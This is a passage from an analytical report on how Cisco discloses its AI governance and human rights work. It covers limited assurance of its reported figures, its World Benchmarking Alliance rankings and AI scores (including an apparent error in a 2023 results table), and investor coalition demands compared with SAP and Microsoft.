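Cisco does not appear to have published the assessment. It describes the assessment in a short paragraph in each of the last two reports, without linking to a copy, and does not mention it on the hub's main human rights page. Cisco does not say in those paragraphs who carried out the assessment, which countries or suppliers it covered, or whether the researchers spoke to any workers. Cisco says that in fiscal 2025 it "continued to use the insights and recommendations" to reduce risks, but it does not say what the recommendations were or which ones it had adopted.

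Cisco gives much better information on the factories that make its hardware. In fiscal 2024, it conducted more than 160 audits of supplier sites and helped return US$1.7 million to more than 2,000 workers as a remedy for forced labor. The gap is understandable because Cisco has had far longer to develop that program. But even the number of data suppliers it had contacted would show whether the study had led to anything.

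### Limited assurance

Cisco pays outside reviewers to check some of the figures in its Purpose Reports, but they provide only limited assurance. This means the reviewer relies more on questions and plausibility checks, and states only that nothing came up to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, the reviewer would have to gather enough evidence to state that the figures are fairly presented. In the statement Cisco (2025) published for fiscal 2025, the reviewer wrote, "we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made".

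Cisco describes this assurance only for environmental data. In the fiscal 2025 report, it lists greenhouse gas emissions, waste and water. Cisco (2025) lists the same three in its index for the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets sustainability reporting standards. In a second assurance statement for the year, Cisco adds the share of its suppliers with public emissions targets. None of this assurance covers the figures on AI training and CIRCUIT, or the claim that an assessment comes before any AI is provided or deployed.

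In its fiscal 2022 report, Cisco noted that limited assurance was also under way for a non-environmental figure, the 848 million people it counted as "positively impacted" by its grants and programs. A count of AI Impact Assessments should be easier to verify, since a reviewer could compare it with the completed files. Judging whether those assessments caught the right problems would require technical knowledge and access to the systems.

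## How outside assessors rate the disclosure

The most detailed outside ratings of Cisco's AI disclosure come from the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), which ranks large companies on their contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark rates 200 technology companies on subjects that include AI, affordable internet access, school technology and carbon emissions, so Cisco's overall rank is a poor measure of its AI governance.

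### How the scoring works

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) scores companies only on information that is public or that they are willing to make public. Under its *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024), an outside research firm collects material from a company's reports, policies and web pages, and WBA's staff check it. WBA then sends the company a pre-filled questionnaire, and the company can correct mistakes or point to other public documents. A company that does not reply cannot appeal its result and has to wait for the next edition.

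WBA gives a company zero on any question for which it finds no information. An excellent internal review that Cisco kept private could therefore score lower than a weak one that it described well, which could earn full credit.

In the 2026 edition, five digital areas make up 80% of the score, and general social conduct makes up the other 20%. Ethical AI is one of three topics in the innovation area and is worth about 5.3 points out of 100. WBA divides those points equally among five requirements, so each is worth slightly more than one point. Cisco could therefore improve its AI disclosure a great deal without moving far up the ranking.

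### Cisco's overall rank

Cisco did well in earlier editions. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Cisco* scorecards rank the company 6th of 100 in 2020, with 1.47 points out of 2, and 5th of 200 in 2023, with 62.6 points out of 100.

Cisco came 3rd on innovation, the area that includes AI ethics, in both 2020 and 2023. These rankings are limited evidence about AI. WBA dates Cisco's AI principles to 2022, two years after the first ranking, and in 2023 the AI questions were only part of one innovation indicator.

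Cisco dropped out of the top ten in 2026. The World Benchmarking Alliance results page lists the tenth company, Telia, at 55.6 points, so Cisco must have lost at least seven points since 2023. Its 2023 score would have put it fourth in 2026. According to the same page, the top ten companies "remain the same" as in 2023, which can't be right if Cisco was fifth that year.

Cisco may also have fallen out of the top 20. The number of North American companies there dropped from eight to four, and three of those are HP, Microsoft and Verizon, so Cisco is below 20th place unless it is the fourth. Wikirate's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark (2026 Methodology)*, part of an online database of company information, has ratings for 195 companies and may include Cisco's exact score.

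AI disclosure probably explains little of the fall, because it carried little weight in either edition. Between editions, WBA stopped giving partial credit and added a separate area for companies' economic contribution, emissions and use of resources. It wrote in the methodology that it was "not yet clear" how the changes would affect individual companies. Cisco could have disclosed as much as before and still scored lower. To separate the effect of the new method from any change in Cisco's disclosure, WBA would have to score Cisco's older documents under the new rules.

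### The 2023 AI results

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) tested a new set of AI criteria in September 2023 and published results for the 52 companies that had AI principles. The criteria, set out in WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), have eight elements worth 0.25 points each, for a maximum of 2.

The table of results has an error that affects Cisco. Each set of answers fits the heading one place to its left. For example, all 52 companies have a "Yes" under the heading for a clear commitment to their principles, but WBA writes in the text that only 24 made one, and exactly 24 have a "Yes" in the next column. With the headings as printed, Cisco met six elements, which gives a score of 1.5.

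The World Benchmarking Alliance probably left out the heading for whether a company has public principles, so the answers on human rights impact assessments fall after the last heading. A second copy of the Alliance's report has the same headings.

| Element | Cisco, headings as printed | Cisco, headings corrected | Companies with "Yes", headings corrected | Total in WBA's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
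| Has public AI principles | Yes | Yes | 52 | 52 |
| Clearly commits to them | Yes | No | 24 | 24 |
| Wrote its own principles | No | Yes | 49 | "Most" |
| Has them in a standalone document | Yes | Yes | 44 | 45 |
| Includes human rights | Yes | Yes | 31 | 31 |
| Has a committee overseeing AI ethics | Yes | Yes | 19 | 19 |
| Explains how it applies the principles | Yes | No | 8 | 8 |
| Conducts human rights impact assessments on AI | No | Not shown | Not shown | 6 |
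| Cisco's score | 1.5 | 1.25 or 1.5 | | |

The corrected version also fits Cisco's documents better. As printed, the table implies that Cisco did not write its own principles, but it did.

Cisco's score was probably 1.25. Six companies have a "Yes" in every column, but WBA gave only three of them full marks, so the other three must have failed the element on human rights impact assessments. Six companies in total passed that element, which leaves three passes among the other 46 companies. Cisco could be one of those three, but that is unlikely.

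Cisco's failure to explain how it applies its principles is surprising, because its framework is meant to explain this. WBA evidently found that the 2022 version lacked enough detail. WBA's data also ended on September 5, 2023, two months before Cisco's chief legal officer published a much fuller account of the AI Impact Assessment.

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) repeated the exercise a year later. The number of companies that explained how they applied their principles rose from 8 to 29, according to *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024). Cisco may well have been among the new ones, since it had published the fuller account and a revised framework by then. WBA's announcement covers only the sector as a whole and links to the underlying data.

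The number of companies with an AI ethics committee or similar body rose from 19 to 41 over the same year. WBA warned that some of these bodies might exist only on paper. Cisco's "Yes" in 2023 therefore shows only that it disclosed a committee.

### Cisco's documents under the 2026 rules

The 2026 edition has five AI requirements, and most companies did badly on them. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of the 200 companies had public AI principles and only 24 explained their AI governance well enough to pass. Nine companies published their first principles in 2025, down from 19 in 2024.

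By this standard, the business site Innovation Leader was right to say in 2024 that Cisco had published more than most companies on AI. In September of that year, 129 of the 200 companies had no public AI principles, so publishing any was enough to exceed most of them.

Stricter criteria partly explain the poor result in 2026. WBA credited six companies with human rights impact assessments on AI in 2023 and 16 in 2024, but none in 2026. It is unlikely that all 16 stopped doing them. WBA cites its "strengthened assessment criteria" and says that only one assessment, which Microsoft commissioned, comes close to meeting them.

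According to the guidance on Wikirate, a company's AI principles must be its own and apply to the whole group. WBA accepts them in a standalone document, on a web page or in a relevant policy, but not in an annual or sustainability report. The guidance on outside frameworks also excludes these reports, even if the company explains that the commitment is official policy or that its highest governing body approved it.

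There are good reasons to publish AI rules outside the annual report. In 2023, WBA argued that a company's rules for AI should be easy for everyone to find, whereas the main readers of long annual reports are investors. Companies also rewrite those reports every year, so a commitment can disappear, as Cisco's 2021 rule on AI design requirements seems to have done.

The table below applies the 2026 requirements to Cisco's documents. The verdicts on Cisco are estimates, not WBA's own results.

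| Requirement | Companies that met it | Likely result for Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Own AI principles for the whole company | 77 | Met |
| Commitment to a recognized regional or international framework | 38 | Probably met |
| Respect for human rights in the principles | 41 | Probably met |
| Human rights impact assessments of AI systems | 0 | Not met |
| Disclosure of how the company governs AI | 24 | Uncertain |

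The requirement on principles is easy for Cisco, because Cisco (2024) sets them out in a document of their own.

Most of the outside frameworks that Cisco cites would not help it meet the next requirement. WBA's list includes the EU AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It omits the NIST guide, the Rome Call, and the G7 guiding principles for advanced AI that Cisco says it aligns with. However, WBA also accepts companies that have signed a formal initiative, such as the EU's AI Pact. Cisco has joined the pact, which should be enough.

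Cisco's 2022 text met the World Benchmarking Alliance's (WBA) human rights criterion, and the 2024 principles still require teams to account for human rights impacts throughout a system's life. But only 41 of the 77 companies with principles passed, so WBA may want a plainer promise to respect human rights than Cisco now gives.

No company, Cisco included, met the requirement on human rights impact assessments. Under the guidance on Wikirate, a company must describe what each assessment covered, who could be affected and what the risks were, and show that it consults those people and keeps monitoring the effects. Cisco came closest with its study of data enrichment workers, but it has disclosed too little about the study to meet these conditions. The study was also about the people who prepare data for AI, while WBA asks about the AI systems a company develops or uses.

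Cisco could pass or fail on governance. WBA complains that few companies disclose who oversees AI risks, how their principles apply across the life of a system, or how they involve outsiders. Cisco discloses something on each point, but it does not name the members of its Responsible AI Committee or describe consulting affected people as part of its AI assessments. WBA also seems to mark strictly, since only 24 companies passed.

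On these estimates, Cisco would have met three or four of the five requirements, earning 3.2 or 4.3 of the 5.3 points for AI. None of the requirements concerns individual products or models, so the technical notes on Webex and the reports on Foundation-Sec-8B probably add little or nothing to its score.

### What investors ask for

WBA also runs a coalition that presses technology companies to disclose more about AI. The coalition began in September 2022 with 33 investors and 12 civil society groups. In its 2023 report, WBA writes that Cisco, SoftBank and the New Zealand telecoms company Spark took part in the launch and published their AI principles afterward.

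That order of events does not show that the coalition influenced Cisco. Some companies told WBA privately that investor pressure had led them to publish principles or to do so sooner, but WBA does not name those companies. It gives only the year, 2022, for Cisco's principles.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) does not include Cisco in its outreach list, which WBA says covers every company that investors tried to engage from 2022 to 2025. In 2023, however, WBA wrote that coalition members had approached all 19 companies that had published principles for the first time since the launch. If Cisco published after the launch, it should have been one of the 19. WBA does not explain the discrepancy or Cisco's absence from the list. Its finding that 52 of 76 companies responded to investors is therefore not evidence about Cisco.

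The coalition had grown to 64 investors by November 2025, with US$11.3 trillion under management. Its questions for companies go further than the scoring rules and would be more useful for judging Cisco. The investors want an AI governance body that includes outside experts, can veto or change products, and discloses its decisions and case studies. They also want a published summary of what each impact assessment covered and recommended.

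Cisco's public documents fall short on all of these points. They do better on other items in the investors' list, such as clear lines of responsibility to senior executives and support for the NIST guide. The investors also suggest that companies consider ISO/IEC 42001, but Cisco shows no public certificate for it.

Cisco also compares well on its disclosure about AI it buys from others. WBA reported in September 2023 that companies rarely made clear how they vetted outside AI tools. Cisco has since disclosed that its AI assessments cover these tools.

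Other companies show that Cisco could disclose more without giving away trade secrets. WBA's 2025 report praises the German software company SAP, which prohibits "red line" uses of AI and has an outside advisory panel. SAP has reviewed about 1,500 AI cases in recent years and says it declines projects that do not meet its standards. Judging by its count for fiscal 2024, Cisco may review AI at a similar rate, but it does not disclose any prohibited uses or refusals.

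Microsoft disclosed more than Cisco about human rights. After shareholders raised concerns about products it supplied to government agencies, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess them and published detailed findings and recommendations. Cisco could start closing that gap fairly easily by publishing a summary of its study of data enrichment workers.
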